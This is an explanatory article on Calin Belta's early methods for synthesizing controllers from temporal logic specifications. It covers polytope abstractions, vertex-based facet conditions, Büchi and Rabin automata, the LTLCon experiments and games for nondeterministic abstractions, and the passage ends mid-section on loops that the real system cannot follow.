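# Calin Belta's early work on controller synthesis from temporal logic specifications

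## What does it mean to synthesize a controller from a temporal logic formula?

Temporal logic control is a branch of control theory in which an engineer states the desired behaviour of a physical system as a logical formula, and an algorithm computes a controller that makes the system satisfy it. Calin Belta, a control theorist at Boston University, developed several of its early methods with students and colleagues between about 2005 and 2017. A mathematical model describes the system's *state*, such as the position of a robot in a room, which changes over time according to known equations. The controller influences how the state changes by choosing an *input*, such as a velocity command, at every moment.

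The work grew out of a mismatch between two fields, described in Kloetzer and Belta's 2008 conference paper *Dealing with Nondeterminism in Symbolic Control*. Control theorists study complicated models, such as systems of differential equations, but usually check them against simple goals, such as settling at an equilibrium or never leaving some set. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct, uses rich specifications but simple finite graphs as models. Richer specifications are useful to control engineers too. *Formal Methods for Control of Traffic Flow* (Coogan, Arcak and Belta, 2016) gives the example of a safety requirement that is too strict to meet, which an engineer can relax by letting the system enter an unsafe condition as long as it always leaves again.

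### The synthesis problem

Marius Kloetzer and Belta stated the problem for continuous-time systems in 2006. In Kloetzer and Belta, *A Fully Automated Framework for Control of Linear Systems from LTL Specifications*, the model is

dx/dt = Ax + b + Bu

where x is the list of numbers that make up the state, u is the input, and A, B and b are fixed. The input has to stay within a given set with flat sides, since real motors have limits. The specification is a formula over linear predicates. A linear predicate is a proposition that is true on one side of a hyperplane in the state space, such as "x1 is below 3".

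The task is to find a set of initial states and a feedback law (a rule that chooses the input based on the current state) so that every trajectory of the controlled system starting from those states satisfies the formula and stays inside a given polytope. A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as an interval on a line or a polygon in the plane. Its sides of highest dimension are called facets.

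The solution includes a set of initial states because from some states no controller can satisfy the formula. For example, the system may drift towards a wall faster than the input can push back. Every trajectory must satisfy the formula, so a controller that works only most of the time is not a solution.

Verification, unlike synthesis, starts with an existing controller and checks whether it meets the specification. If it doesn't, the engineer has to redesign it. Tabuada and Pappas (2006), in *Linear Time Logic Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, point out that for most systems of interest even simple verification questions, such as whether the state can ever reach a given set, are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them. They argue for methods that satisfy the specification by construction, so that the finished design needs no further check. The proof covers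 only the model, so it does not apply if the real robot slips on a wet floor and the equations don't account for slipping.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating how the truth of propositions must unfold over an infinite sequence. It adds a few temporal operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬): "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "until" (U) and "next" (○). Some tasks for a robot look like this:

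| Task | Formula | Co-safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | ◇goal | yes |
| Reach the goal and never touch an obstacle | ◇goal ∧ □¬obstacle | no |
| Touch no obstacle before reaching the goal | ¬obstacle U goal | yes |
| Visit a and afterwards b | ◇(a ∧ ◇b) | yes |
| Visit a infinitely often | □◇a | no |

Swapping the two operators in the last row gives ◇□a, which requires the robot to enter a at some point and stay there forever. The fourth formula also allows the robot to cross b on its way to a, as long as it returns to b afterward. Adding ¬b U a forbids the early visit.

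The last column concerns a fragment of LTL that became important in Belta's later work. A formula is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a finite prefix that guarantees satisfaction. For example, once the robot has reached the goal, nothing it does afterwards can make ◇goal false. No finite prefix guarantees □◇a, because the robot might stop coming back afterwards. Aydin Gol, Lazar and Belta (2014), in *Language-Guided Controller Synthesis for Linear Systems*, work mainly with the *syntactically* co-safe fragment, which a program can recognise from how the formula is written. It allows "next", "until" and "eventually", but allows "not" only directly in front of a proposition. This restriction excludes "always", since □a means the same as ¬◇¬a.

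As the second and third rows of the table show, a co-safe formula can require the robot to avoid obstacles until it reaches the goal, but not forever afterward. This limitation doesn't matter for a task that ends at the goal, but it is serious for a surveillance robot.

### From a trajectory to a word

A trajectory is a continuous curve, while LTL applies to sequences, so the two need a bridge. Take a robot in a corridor, with its position x between 0 and 3, and two linear predicates: p is "x is below 1" and q is "x is below 2". They cut the corridor into a left region where both hold, a middle region where only q holds, and a right region where neither does. A robot that starts at 2.5, drives left and parks at 0.5 produces the sequence

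{ }, {q}, {p, q}, {p, q}, {p, q}, …

The *word* of a robot's trajectory is a sequence whose entries are the sets of predicates that hold in each region the robot passes through. The trajectory satisfies a formula exactly when its word does.

The rules differ slightly between continuous and discrete time. In Kloetzer and Belta's continuous-time definition, the word gets one entry for each region the robot passes through, however long it stays there, and an entry repeats only if the robot never leaves. The "next" operator then has no meaningful relation to elapsed time, so they drop it from the logic. They also use only strict inequalities, reasoning that a noisy sensor cannot confirm an exact value.

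In discrete time the state jumps from one instant to the next, and the word has one entry per instant, so "next" means one time step later. The word omits what happens between instants, so a fast robot could pass through a thin obstacle without the obstacle appearing in the word.

### Abstractions and automata

The corridor still has infinitely many states. The usual way to make the problem finite is to build an abstraction, a finite graph called a transition system. Each node stands for a region of the continuous state space, and each edge stands for a possible move between regions. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ regions, because each predicate can be true or false, but many combinations are usually empty. In the corridor, for example, no state has x below 1 but not below 2.

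Suppose the robot obeys dx/dt = u, with u between −1 and 1. Following Kloetzer and Belta, we draw an edge from one region to a neighbour if some feedback controller drives *every* state of the first region through the shared facet in finite time, and a loop at a region if some controller keeps every state inside forever. All these controllers exist for this robot, so the graph has the edges left ↔ middle ↔ right and a loop at each node. This abstraction is deterministic because an input (here, a choice of controller) determines the next region, whereas in a nondeterministic abstraction an input may lead to any of several regions.

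The formula □◇p requires the robot to visit the left region infinitely often. Every LTL formula can be translated into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts an infinite sequence if some run over it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For this formula, two states are enough: "waiting" and "arrived", with "arrived" accepting. The automaton moves to "arrived" whenever the robot is in the left region and to "waiting" whenever it is in either of the other regions. Tabuada and Pappas note that in the worst case the size of the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, though they add that automata seldom come near that size in practice.

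The product automaton combines the two graphs to track both the robot's region and its progress towards satisfying the formula. Only three of the six possible pairs can occur: (left, arrived), (middle, waiting) and (right, waiting). The algorithm searches for a path to an accepting pair that the system can keep revisiting forever. Starting from the right region, it finds the path right, middle, left, left and so on. The resulting controller applies u = −1 in the right and middle regions and u = 0.5 − x in the left region, which pulls the robot towards 0.5 and keeps it there.

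In this example, the robot's current region alone determines what it should do. If the formula also required infinitely many visits to the right region, a robot in the middle would need a record of which end it had visited last. The automaton state stores that record, so the controller as a whole is a *hybrid* system, which combines continuous feedback laws with discrete switching between them.

### Sound, complete and conservative

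A synthesis method is sound if every controller it returns is correct. It is complete if it finds a controller whenever one exists, and conservative if it can miss controllers that exist.

The corridor method can easily miss a controller that exists. Suppose the floor slopes, so that the robot obeys dx/dt = 0.4x + u with the same limits on u. The drift to the right has speed 0.8 at x = 2, which full power to the left can overcome, but speed 1.2 at x = 3, which it can't. So no controller can drive the robot into the middle from every point in the right region. The edge from right to middle disappears, and the method gives only the left and middle regions as starting places, even though a robot starting at 2.2 could reach the left region. Cutting the right region in two at 2.4 would recover most of the lost states but would make the graph bigger.

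Kloetzer and Belta name two sources of conservatism in their method. The first is that it accepts or rejects each region as a whole. The second is that it uses only controllers that either keep the state inside a region or drive it out through one particular facet. This excludes controllers that guarantee an exit through one of two facets without fixing which one.

An abstraction can also have too many edges. Coogan and colleagues describe abstractions that *over-approximate* a system, meaning they include every move the real system can make and possibly spurious moves that it never makes. A controller that satisfies the specification under all of these moves also satisfies it under the real ones, so the method remains sound. But the spurious moves may make the task look impossible, in which case the algorithm returns no controller.

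Kloetzer and Belta call their 2008 algorithm complete, meaning that it finds a strategy for the finite graph whenever the graph admits one. It does not recover states lost in building the graph. For completeness with respect to the original system, one wants an equivalent abstraction, or *bisimulation*, in which the system and the abstraction can match each other's every move. Finite bisimulations exist only for some classes of systems.

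### What existed before 2006

Paulo Tabuada and George Pappas identified one of those classes. They proved a first result in *Model checking LTL over controllable linear systems is decidable* (2003) and gave the theorem for synthesis in a 2006 journal article. The theorem covers discrete-time linear systems, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), that are controllable, which means that suitable inputs can take the system from any state to any other. If the entries of A and B are rational, an algorithm can decide whether a controller exists for a given LTL formula, and can compute one if it does.

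The proof works by repeatedly splitting the regions that the predicates define. If some states of a region P can reach another region in one step and others cannot, the procedure splits P into those two groups, and it continues until no such region remains. This might never end for a general system, but it does end for a controllable one, because after a bounded number of steps the inputs have completely overwritten the effect of the starting state.

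Tabuada and Pappas illustrate this with two vehicles in one lane. The gap y1 and a second variable y2 follow y1(t+1) = y2(t) and y2(t+1) = u(t), and the vehicles must come close enough to communicate (y1 between −½ and ½) at least once every three steps. The procedure starts with two regions, close and not close, and stops at four. Since y2 is the next value of y1, the regions only need to distinguish whether each variable is between −½ and ½.

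The conditions are fairly demanding. The inputs must be unlimited, because a weak motor cannot cancel the effect of the starting state in a fixed number of steps. The predicates may involve only certain combinations of the state variables, as many as there are independent inputs. In the vehicle example, they may involve y1 but not y2. The authors also leave for later a careful study of how much computation the method requires.

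Georgios Fainekos, Hadas Kress-Gazit and Pappas approached the problem from robotics in *Hybrid Controllers for Path Planning* (2005). They consider a planar robot that can move in any direction (dx/dt = u) in a polygonal environment, possibly with holes, which they divide into triangles. Such a robot can always move between triangles that share an edge, so the abstraction depends only on the map. They use a Büchi automaton to find the sequences of triangles that satisfy the formula, choose the shortest, and use known controllers to drive the robot from triangle to triangle. The controller still works if an adversary picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere, provided the adversary does this only finitely often and never puts the robot in a place that already violates the formula.

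Kloetzer and Belta presented their 2006 paper as an extension of both lines of work. They wrote that Tabuada and Pappas had concentrated on existence and computability and had given no computational formulas for the controllers. This is a little harsh on the journal article, which appeared that December and does define the set of permitted inputs at each state. But its algorithm relies on quantifier elimination, a general algebraic procedure that often requires a great deal of computation. Kloetzer and Belta wanted to use only operations on polytopes and searches on graphs, and to handle continuous time and limits on the input. They objected that the robotics work was limited to two dimensions, assumed a ready-made triangulation and left out drift. With drift, two regions can share a facet that no controller can drive the system across, as on the sloping corridor, so the map no longer determines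 the graph. In exchange, they gave up completeness, so their method may find no controller even when one exists.

The main works that followed from this starting point are:

- **2006:** Kloetzer and Belta present the first version of their method for continuous-time linear systems.
- **2008:** They publish the full journal version and, in the separate paper on nondeterminism, treat an uncertain next region as the move of an opponent in a game.
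- **2012:** Aydin Gol, Lazar and Belta (2012), in *Language-Guided Controller Synthesis for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, let the formula guide the division of the state space.
- **2014:** The journal version by Aydin Gol and colleagues extends that method to piecewise affine systems, which follow a different affine rule in each of finitely many polytopes, and to full LTL.
- **2017:** Belta, Yordanov and Aydin Gol (2017), in *Formal Methods for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, bring the discrete-time work together in a textbook.

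## How did Kloetzer and Belta's 2008 method control a linear system?

In the corridor example, it was easy to see which moves the robot could make. With drift, limited inputs and several dimensions, an algorithm has to determine which moves are possible. Kloetzer and Belta's method does this with linear inequalities. It then searches the resulting graph for a way to satisfy the formula and turns what it finds into a controller. The model is still dx/dt = Ax + b + Bu, where u is confined to a set U with flat sides.

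### Cutting up the state space

The method divides the bounding polytope along the hyperplanes of all the predicates. For each combination of true and false predicates, a program checks whether the corresponding inequalities have a common solution inside the polytope. Each combination that has a solution defines a region of the abstraction.

All the regions are polytopes too. The next step uses the fact that every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its vertices (its corners).

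### Testing a region at its vertices

As in the corridor, an edge requires a feedback law that drives every state of a region out through the shared facet. There are infinitely many states and feedback laws, so they cannot be checked one by one. Habets and van Schuppen (2004), in *A control problem for affine dynamical systems on a full-dimensional polytope*, reduced the problem to linear inequalities at the region's vertices.

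Suppose the controller applies the input uⱼ at the vertex vⱼ. The velocity of the state there is

wⱼ = Avⱼ + Buⱼ + b

Each facet Fᵢ has an outward normal hᵢ, a vector that is perpendicular to the facet and points out of the region. The product hᵢ·wⱼ is positive if the velocity has a component in that outward direction. Let F₁ be the facet through which the state should leave. A continuous feedback law that drives every state out through F₁ in finite time exists if U contains inputs uⱼ such that:

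- h₁·wⱼ > 0 at every vertex
- hᵢ·wⱼ ≤ 0 at every vertex, for each facet Fᵢ other than F₁ that contains the vertex

The first condition keeps the state moving towards the exit, and the second closes the other facets.

Kloetzer and Belta add a theorem for the loops in the graph. A continuous feedback law can keep the state in the region forever if and only if U contains inputs such that hᵢ·wⱼ ≤ 0 at every vertex, for every facet containing that vertex. These are the conditions for leaving through a facet, except that no facet is an exit.

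These tests require little computation. Habets and van Schuppen (2000) point out in *A Control Problem for Affine Dynamical Systems on a Full-Dimensional Simplex* that each input uⱼ appears only in the inequalities of its own vertex. A program can therefore solve a small problem at each vertex instead of one large problem for the region.

### From vertex inputs to a feedback law

The controller also needs an input for every state between the vertices. Kloetzer and Belta divide the region into simplices, which are triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in space and their equivalents in higher dimensions. Every point x of a simplex is a weighted average of the simplex's vertices in exactly one way:

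x = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …, where the weights λⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1

The controller uses the same weights for the input:

u(x) = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …

The method divides the region into simplices because the weights would not be unique in a shape such as a square, whose centre is the midpoint of both diagonals. This division is used only to calculate the input and adds no nodes to the graph. Two neighbouring simplices give the same input on their common side, so the feedback law is continuous across the region. It stays within the input limits because U is convex.

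Because the model is affine, the velocity at x is also a weighted average of the vertex velocities, λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … . If all the vertex velocities have a positive component towards the exit, so does the velocity everywhere in the region. Likewise, if the velocity does not point outwards at any vertex of a closed facet, it does not point outwards anywhere on that facet.

Kloetzer and Belta require the inequalities to be strict because a state that slid along a facet would be on the boundary of a predicate, where its word is undefined. With strict inequalities, a state that starts inside the region never touches a closed facet, and it crosses the exit facet at an interior point, away from the edges and corners where other regions may meet.

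### A one-dimensional illustration

Take the system dx/dt = x + u on the interval from 0 to 1. This example is an illustration and does not come from the papers. The vertices are 0 and 1, and the velocities there are u₀ and 1 + u₁. The strict inequalities become:

| Behaviour | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | u between −2 and 2 | u between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit right | u₀ > 0 | u₁ > −1 | u = 1 − x | u = 0.5 |
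| Stay inside | u₀ > 0 | u₁ < −1 | u = 1 − 3x | impossible |
| Exit left | u₀ < 0 | u₁ < −1 | u = −1 − x | impossible |

With the wider limits, u = 1 − x gives dx/dt = 1, so the state moves right at constant speed. The law u = 1 − 3x gives dx/dt = 1 − 2x, which pulls the state towards 0.5. With the narrower limits, the input can't overcome the drift near x = 1, so the graph loses two edges and only the exit to the right remains.

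Habets and van Schuppen's 2000 report also gives an upper bound on the time a trajectory takes to leave a simplex. The bound is the largest distance to the exit facet divided by the lowest speed towards it at any vertex. For u = 0.5, the vertex speeds are 0.5 and 1.5, so the bound is 2 time units. The slowest trajectory starts at 0 and takes about 1.1.

Usually many vertex inputs satisfy the inequalities, so the program has to choose among them. For an exit, Kloetzer and Belta pick the inputs that push hardest in the direction from the region's centre to the next region's centre. For a loop, they pick those that push hardest towards the region's own centre. In the example with wide limits, their rule would replace u = 1 − x with u = 2.

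### Finding a run

Kloetzer and Belta take the product of the finished graph and a Büchi automaton for the formula, as in the corridor example. They search it for a run with a finite *prefix* that leads to an accepting state and a *suffix* that returns to that state and repeats forever. If any accepting run exists, one of this form does too, because an accepting run in a finite graph must visit some accepting state more than once, and the system can repeat the stretch between two visits. If a region has several such runs, they take the shortest, which the 2008 version finds with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method.

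A loop in this graph means staying in a region forever, so a run that took the loop twice and then moved on would contradict the loop's meaning. Kloetzer and Belta prove that the runs they select never contain such a finite repetition, so a region follows itself only when it is the whole suffix.

This is the second reason for dropping the "next" operator, besides the fact that it has no relation to elapsed time. A formula without "next" can't distinguish one visit to a region from two in a row, so the search never needs a finite repetition. Dropping "next" is also harmless here because the operator adds expressive power only for words that contain finite repetitions, which these systems never produce. For example, if a and b label two different regions and the robot is in a, then a U b already requires b to be the next region it enters.

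An ordinary model checker, which verifies a finite system against a formula, wasn't suitable for this search. It translates the *negation* of the formula into an automaton and checks that the automaton's product with the system has no accepting run, which proves that the system never violates the formula. A designer could give it the negated task and use the counterexample as a plan, but Kloetzer and Belta wanted a short run from every region that has one.

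The "stutter extension" rule used in related methods also posed a technical obstacle. It adds a loop to any accepting state of the product that has no outgoing transitions, treating a run that stops as one that stays in its last region forever. In Kloetzer and Belta's graph, a missing loop may mean that the system cannot stay in that region. The narrow-limit example has no loop, and adding one would produce a plan to remain in a region that the drift forces the system to leave.

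### From the run to a switching controller

At each position in the run, the controller applies the feedback law for the current region and the next one. When the state crosses into the next region, the controller moves to the next position and switches to that position's law. After the last position of the suffix, it returns to the suffix's start, so a finite list of laws is enough for an infinite run.

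Kloetzer and Belta's main theorem states that every trajectory satisfies the formula and stays in the bounding polytope, provided that it starts in a region from which the search found a run. The proof follows the construction:

1. The state starts inside the first region of a run. If the run moves on, the facet theorem guarantees that the state reaches the shared facet in finite time and crosses it. If the run stays, the invariance theorem keeps the state inside.
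2. Because the inequalities are strict, the state crosses directly into the intended region. Repeating the argument for every position shows that the trajectory visits the regions in the order of the run.
3. The trajectory therefore has the same word as the run. The Büchi automaton accepts this word, so the trajectory satisfies the formula.
4. No edge leads out of the bounding polytope, so the trajectory never leaves it.

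The theorem does not guarantee how long the state will stay in a region. The facet theorem requires the velocity to point outwards everywhere on the exit facet. If the run goes from region a to region b and straight back to a, the state crosses the shared facet into b, the controller switches, and the new law immediately pushes the state back across the same facet. The word includes a visit to b, although the robot spends almost no time there.

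If the suffix consists of only these two regions, the controller would have to switch at the facet infinitely often in zero time. Kloetzer and Belta's definition of a word explicitly covers such "Zeno-type behaviors", but a real motor could not follow these commands.

### The LTLCon experiments

Kloetzer and Belta implemented the method in LTLCon, a free Matlab package. The user enters the bounding polytope, the system's matrices and the formula, and the program plots trajectories from chosen starting points if it finds a solution. It uses an existing package, CDD, to convert between the vertices of a polytope and the inequalities that describe it, and another, LTL2BA, to translate formulas into Büchi automata. CPS-VO's *LTLCon*, an entry in the tool directory of an online community for research on cyber-physical systems, lists the package as inactive.

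The first test was a robot-like task in the plane. The system was

dx₁/dt = 0.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ + u₁ + 0.5

dx₂/dt = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + u₂ + 0.5

with both inputs between −2 and 2. The two inputs can push the state in any direction, so without limits on their size every pair of regions with a common facet would have edges both ways. Any edge missing between neighbours is due to the limits.

The task used ten predicates to describe three target areas, r1, r2 and r3, and three obstacles, o1, o2 and o3:

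□(◇(r1 ∧ ◇(r2 ∧ ◇r3)) ∧ ¬(o1 ∨ o2 ∨ o3))

The robot must visit r1, then r2, then r3, repeating this sequence infinitely often, and must never enter an obstacle. Ten predicates allow 1,024 combinations of truth values, but only 33 occurred inside the polytope. Obstacles took up eight of the 33 corresponding regions.

On a Pentium 4 computer with 1 GB of memory, LTLCon needed the following times:

| Step | Result | Time |
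|---|---|---|
| Build the graph | 33 regions | 0.9 seconds |
| Translate the formula | 9 automaton states | 2.2 seconds |
| Find the runs | a run from each region that has one | about 11 seconds |

When the robot starts at (−2.66, −1.33), the run has a prefix of two regions and a suffix of fourteen. The suffix passes through region 23 three times and leaves to a different neighbour each time, so the controller needs three different feedback laws there. The robot also crosses r2 a second time on its way back from r3, which the formula allows.

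The same run shows that the robot can "visit" a region without going far into it. The robot enters r2 from region 23 and returns straight to region 23, and on every lap after the first it enters and leaves r1 through region 3. In both places the controller turns the state around at the facet. An engineer who wants the robot to go deeper into a target has to mark off a smaller area inside it with extra predicates and name that area in the formula.

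The 2008 version gives n·2ⁿ·(2ⁿ + 1) states as the worst-case size of the product automaton, or about 10.5 million when n = 10. The product in the planar test had 34 × 9 = 306 states, where 34 is one more than the number of regions. It was much smaller than the bound because most combinations of predicates were empty and the formula's automaton was small. Another formula or arrangement of hyperplanes might not produce such a small product.

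A second test had four state variables and 15 predicates. LTLCon found 295 regions and built the graph in 68 seconds, which was about 75 times as long as in the planar case for about nine times as many regions. The conference paper gives no time for solving a task on this graph, so the test shows only how the first half of the method scales.

### Which controllers the method misses

Kloetzer and Belta call their method "obviously conservative". Their 2006 paper gives three reasons:

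- **Whole regions:** The method drops an edge if even one state in the region cannot make the move, as on the sloping corridor.
- **Affine feedback:** The method considers only feedback laws that are affine on each simplex, although other laws might succeed.
- **Sufficient conditions:** The facet inequalities guarantee that a controller exists, but on a general polytope a controller may exist even if they fail.

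The third problem can arise in a square whose exit is the right-hand side, when the input limits allow only a velocity straight down at the top left corner. The inequalities fail at that corner because the state makes no progress to the right. But if the velocities at the other three corners point right, the state can move down first and then leave through the exit.

Kloetzer and Belta defend the use of whole regions on practical grounds. Unlike a controller designed for isolated points, one that works for every state in a region tolerates errors in the starting position and in the measurement of the current state.

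Kloetzer and Belta also considered dividing the bounding polytope into simplices from the start. Habets and van Schuppen had proved that the facet conditions are both necessary and sufficient on a simplex, so this would remove the third source of conservatism. It would also allow smooth trajectories. But they knew of no algorithm that could do this in more than two dimensions while respecting the predicates' hyperplanes. The division could also produce far more regions. In the four-dimensional test, a division based on the points where the hyperplanes intersect would have produced 17,509 simplices instead of 295 regions.

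Using simplices would not have solved the problem completely, because Habets and van Schuppen's result requires the state to leave as soon as it reaches the exit facet. Roszak and Broucke drop this requirement in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Reachability on a Simplex* (2005). In their example, one vertex of a triangle would need an input both below −11 and at least 0.5, so the original test fails even with unlimited inputs. An affine feedback law still drives every state out through the desired side. From that vertex, which lies on the exit side, the state first moves into the triangle and leaves later.

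Roszak and Broucke replaced the fixed direction h₁ with any direction in which the state makes progress at every vertex. Such a direction exists exactly when the controlled system has no equilibrium (a point where the state would come to rest) in the simplex. In the same year, Habets and van Schuppen also removed the immediate exit requirement in *Control to facet problems for affine systems on simplices and polytopes*, acknowledging that they had needed it only "for technical reasons".

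Later work also clarified the restriction to affine feedback. In *Reach Control on Simplices by Continuous State Feedback*, Broucke showed that on a simplex, affine feedback can drive the state to a chosen facet whenever continuous feedback can. In *Monotonic Reach Control on Polytopes*, Helwa and Broucke found necessary and sufficient conditions for general polytopes in certain geometric situations.

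The more general test is harder to compute because, when the direction of progress is unknown, the inequalities contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear. Habets, Collins and van Schuppen (2012) report in *Control to facet by piecewise-affine output feedback* that linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a controller can block a given set of facets, but that the full problem of forcing an exit is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Kloetzer and Belta's program has to run its test for every pair of neighbouring regions. They fixed the direction in advance, which kept each test linear but missed some controllers.

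## What if a control input can lead to more than one region?

In Kloetzer and Belta's first method, the system always leaves a region through one chosen facet. Habets, Collins and van Schuppen showed in 2006 that where no feedback law guarantees such an exit, another law may still drive every state out through one of several facets. Adding these laws gives the controller more options, but it makes the abstraction nondeterministic because the same input can lead to different regions. Kloetzer and Belta showed how to control such an abstraction in their 2008 paper on nondeterminism.

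### Why a fixed plan fails

Their example is the system

dx₁/dt = −0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₁ + 0.7

dx₂/dt = 0.5x₁ − 0.8x₂ + u₂ + 0.5

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The state stays in a rectangle, which they divide into 14 triangles, q1 to q14. The task is to visit q6 and q12 at some point, in either order:

◇q6 ∧ ◇q12

The earlier method finds 27 moves between triangles, including loops. None of them starts in q1, q2 or q14, and the only one from q13 leads to q14. The method therefore succeeds from every triangle except these four.

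One feedback law drives every state of q1 into either q2 or q8, but no law drives them all into q2 or all into q8. Kloetzer and Belta found 11 such uncertain moves. For example, q2 has an input that leads to q4 or q5, and q14 has one that leads to q7 or q11.

With these moves, a controller can no longer follow a list of feedback laws prepared in advance. If the list begins with q1, q8, q6 and the state crosses into q2 instead, the next law on the list will be wrong. The controller has to check which region the state has entered before choosing the next law. Searching the graph for a path is also not enough, since a path only shows that the task succeeds if every uncertain move leads to the intended region.

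The exact position inside q1 determines which way the state goes, but the abstraction doesn't record it. Kloetzer and Belta therefore treat the problem as a game. The controller, or *protagonist*, chooses an input, and an imaginary opponent, the *adversary*, chooses the next region from those the input allows. A strategy that wins against every adversary satisfies the formula wherever the state goes.

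### Forcing a visit

The main tool for solving these games is the *attractor* of a set, which contains every state from which the controller can reach the set whatever the opponent does. To compute it, an algorithm starts with the set itself. In each round it adds every state that has an input whose possible outcomes all lie in the set built so far, and it stops when a round adds nothing.

In the 14-triangle graph, the attractor of q12 grows like this:

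| Round | Added | Inputs that justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q3, q10 | both can move to q12 |
| 2 | q4, q11 | both can move to q10 |
| 3 | q5 | to q11 |
| 4 | q2, q9 | q2 to q4 or q5; q9 to q5 |
| 5 | q7, q8 | both can move to q9 |
| 6 | q1, q6, q14 | q1 to q2 or q8; q6 to q7; q14 to q7 or q11 |
| 7 | q13 | to q14 |

Triangle q13 also has an input that leads to q12 or q14, but that input doesn't help in the first round because the opponent would choose q14. By the seventh round, the attractor contains all 14 triangles. The table also gives the strategy. In each triangle, the controller applies the listed input, and every possible outcome is a triangle from an earlier round, so the state reaches q12 in at most seven moves.

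Kloetzer and Belta combine the graph with a Büchi automaton to handle both targets. The automaton's four states record whether the system has visited neither target, only q6, only q12, or both. The product has 14 × 4 = 56 states, and the controller can win from all of them, so it can complete the task from every triangle. The whole computation took less than a second. In their simulation, two trajectories start in q1 and pass through different triangles, but both satisfy the formula.

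For a general Büchi automaton, the controller must force infinitely many visits to accepting states. The algorithm starts with all accepting states and discards those from which the controller cannot force a return to the set in one or more moves. Discarding a state may make other returns impossible, so the algorithm repeats the check until there are no more states to discard. The winning region is the attractor of the remaining states. The best input depends only on the current product state, so the controller again only has to remember the automaton's state.

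Kloetzer and Belta had first tried to use standard games, in which each state of the graph belongs to one of two players. The simplest translation gives the opponent every state that has an uncertain input, so the controller can't choose the input there. *Managing non-determinism in symbolic robot motion planning and control* (2007) splits the states between the players instead, but this method could still miss solutions. On the 14-triangle example, both translations failed from the same four triangles as the deterministic method.

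### Formulas that need more than a Büchi automaton

The 2008 algorithm requires a *deterministic* Büchi automaton, in which each entry of the word determines the next automaton state. Some formulas have no such automaton, and the standard example is ◇□p ("eventually always p").

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton handles ◇□p by guessing when p has become permanently true. It accepts a word if at least one guess is right. In a game, the controller would have to commit to a guess before seeing the opponent's remaining moves, and the opponent could then make the guess wrong by making p false again.

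Kloetzer and Belta argue that the restriction matters little, because most formulas for control tasks have a suitable deterministic automaton. But ◇□p has no such automaton, and it expresses the common task of bringing a system to a target region and keeping it there.

In *Temporal Logic Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012), Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues removed the restriction by using Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of sets of states, and it accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. For ◇□p, two states are enough, "in" when p holds and "out" when it doesn't, with the single pair ({in}, {out}). Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, so the controller never has to choose between automaton transitions.

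### Grouping the inputs of a piecewise affine system

The 2012 article also moves from linear systems to piecewise affine (PWA) ones, whose affine rule depends on the region:

x(t+1) = Aᵢx(t) + Bᵢu(t) + cᵢ, when x(t) is in region i

Such systems can approximate nonlinear ones as closely as desired, and engineers can fit them to experimental data. Yordanov and Belta (2009) had published a first version of the method under the same title, using the earlier procedures for the finite graph.

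Time is now discrete, so states do not have to leave a region through a facet. A given input takes a region's states to a new polytope, which may overlap several regions. Yordanov and colleagues group each region's inputs by the exact set of regions the states can reach under them. This replaces infinitely many inputs with finitely many groups, which the program can compute with operations on polytopes.

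In the corridor from the first section, suppose that x(t+1) = x(t) + u, with u between −1 and 1, and that the robot is somewhere in the middle region, between 1 and 2.

| Input | Possible next regions | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | left | no |
| −1 < u < 0 | left or middle | yes |
| u = 0 | middle | no |
| 0 < u < 1 | middle or right | yes |
| u = 1 | right | no |

The method keeps a group only if it contains a ball of inputs with a radius larger than a chosen tolerance ε, and it uses the centre of that ball as the input. In the corridor, these inputs are −0.5 and 0.5. The method discards the three single inputs because the slightest motor error would change the possible outcomes.

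The program also excludes inputs that could take the state out of the bounding polytope. If a region has no inputs left, the program removes it, along with every input elsewhere that might lead there, and repeats this until every remaining region has an input. The resulting controller only needs to observe the current region, and it tolerates input errors smaller than ε. However, the program may discard precise inputs that would have determined the next region, as it does in the corridor.

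### Three kinds of games

The product of this abstraction and a Rabin automaton gives a *Rabin game*. Yordanov and colleagues solve it with an algorithm by Florian Horn, which uses attractors for both players. To satisfy a pair (G, B), the controller must visit G infinitely often and B only finitely often. The algorithm first sets aside the states from which the opponent can force a visit to B. Among the remaining states, it looks for ones where the controller can keep returning to G. The controller wins from these states and from any state where it can force a visit to them. It may pass through B on the way, since finitely many visits are allowed. The algorithm then removes the winning states and repeats the search on the smaller graph. If the automaton has several pairs, the algorithm also has to consider the other pairs within the smaller games.

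Many formulas don't need this much work. Belta, Yordanov and Aydin Gol (2017), in *Finite Temporal Logic Control*, a chapter of their textbook, match three classes of formulas to three games:

| Formula | Game | What the controller must force | Time to solve the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-safe | Reachability | one visit to an accepting state | proportional to states × inputs |
| Has a deterministic Büchi automaton | Büchi | infinitely many visits to accepting states | proportional to states² × inputs |
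| Any LTL formula | Rabin | infinitely many visits to G and finitely many to B, for some pair | exponential in the number of pairs |

"States" here means states of the product. The 14-triangle task is co-safe, so a single attractor computation would have solved it. If the task also required returning to both triangles infinitely often, it would be a true Büchi game.

### Loops that the real system cannot follow

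In the corridor, the input 0.5 leads from the middle region to either the middle or the right region. The abstraction therefore contains a loop at the middle region, and an opponent could use it to keep the robot there forever. But the real robot moves half a unit in every step, so it leaves after at most two steps. An algorithm that allows the loop to repeat forever will find no way for the controller to force the robot to the right.

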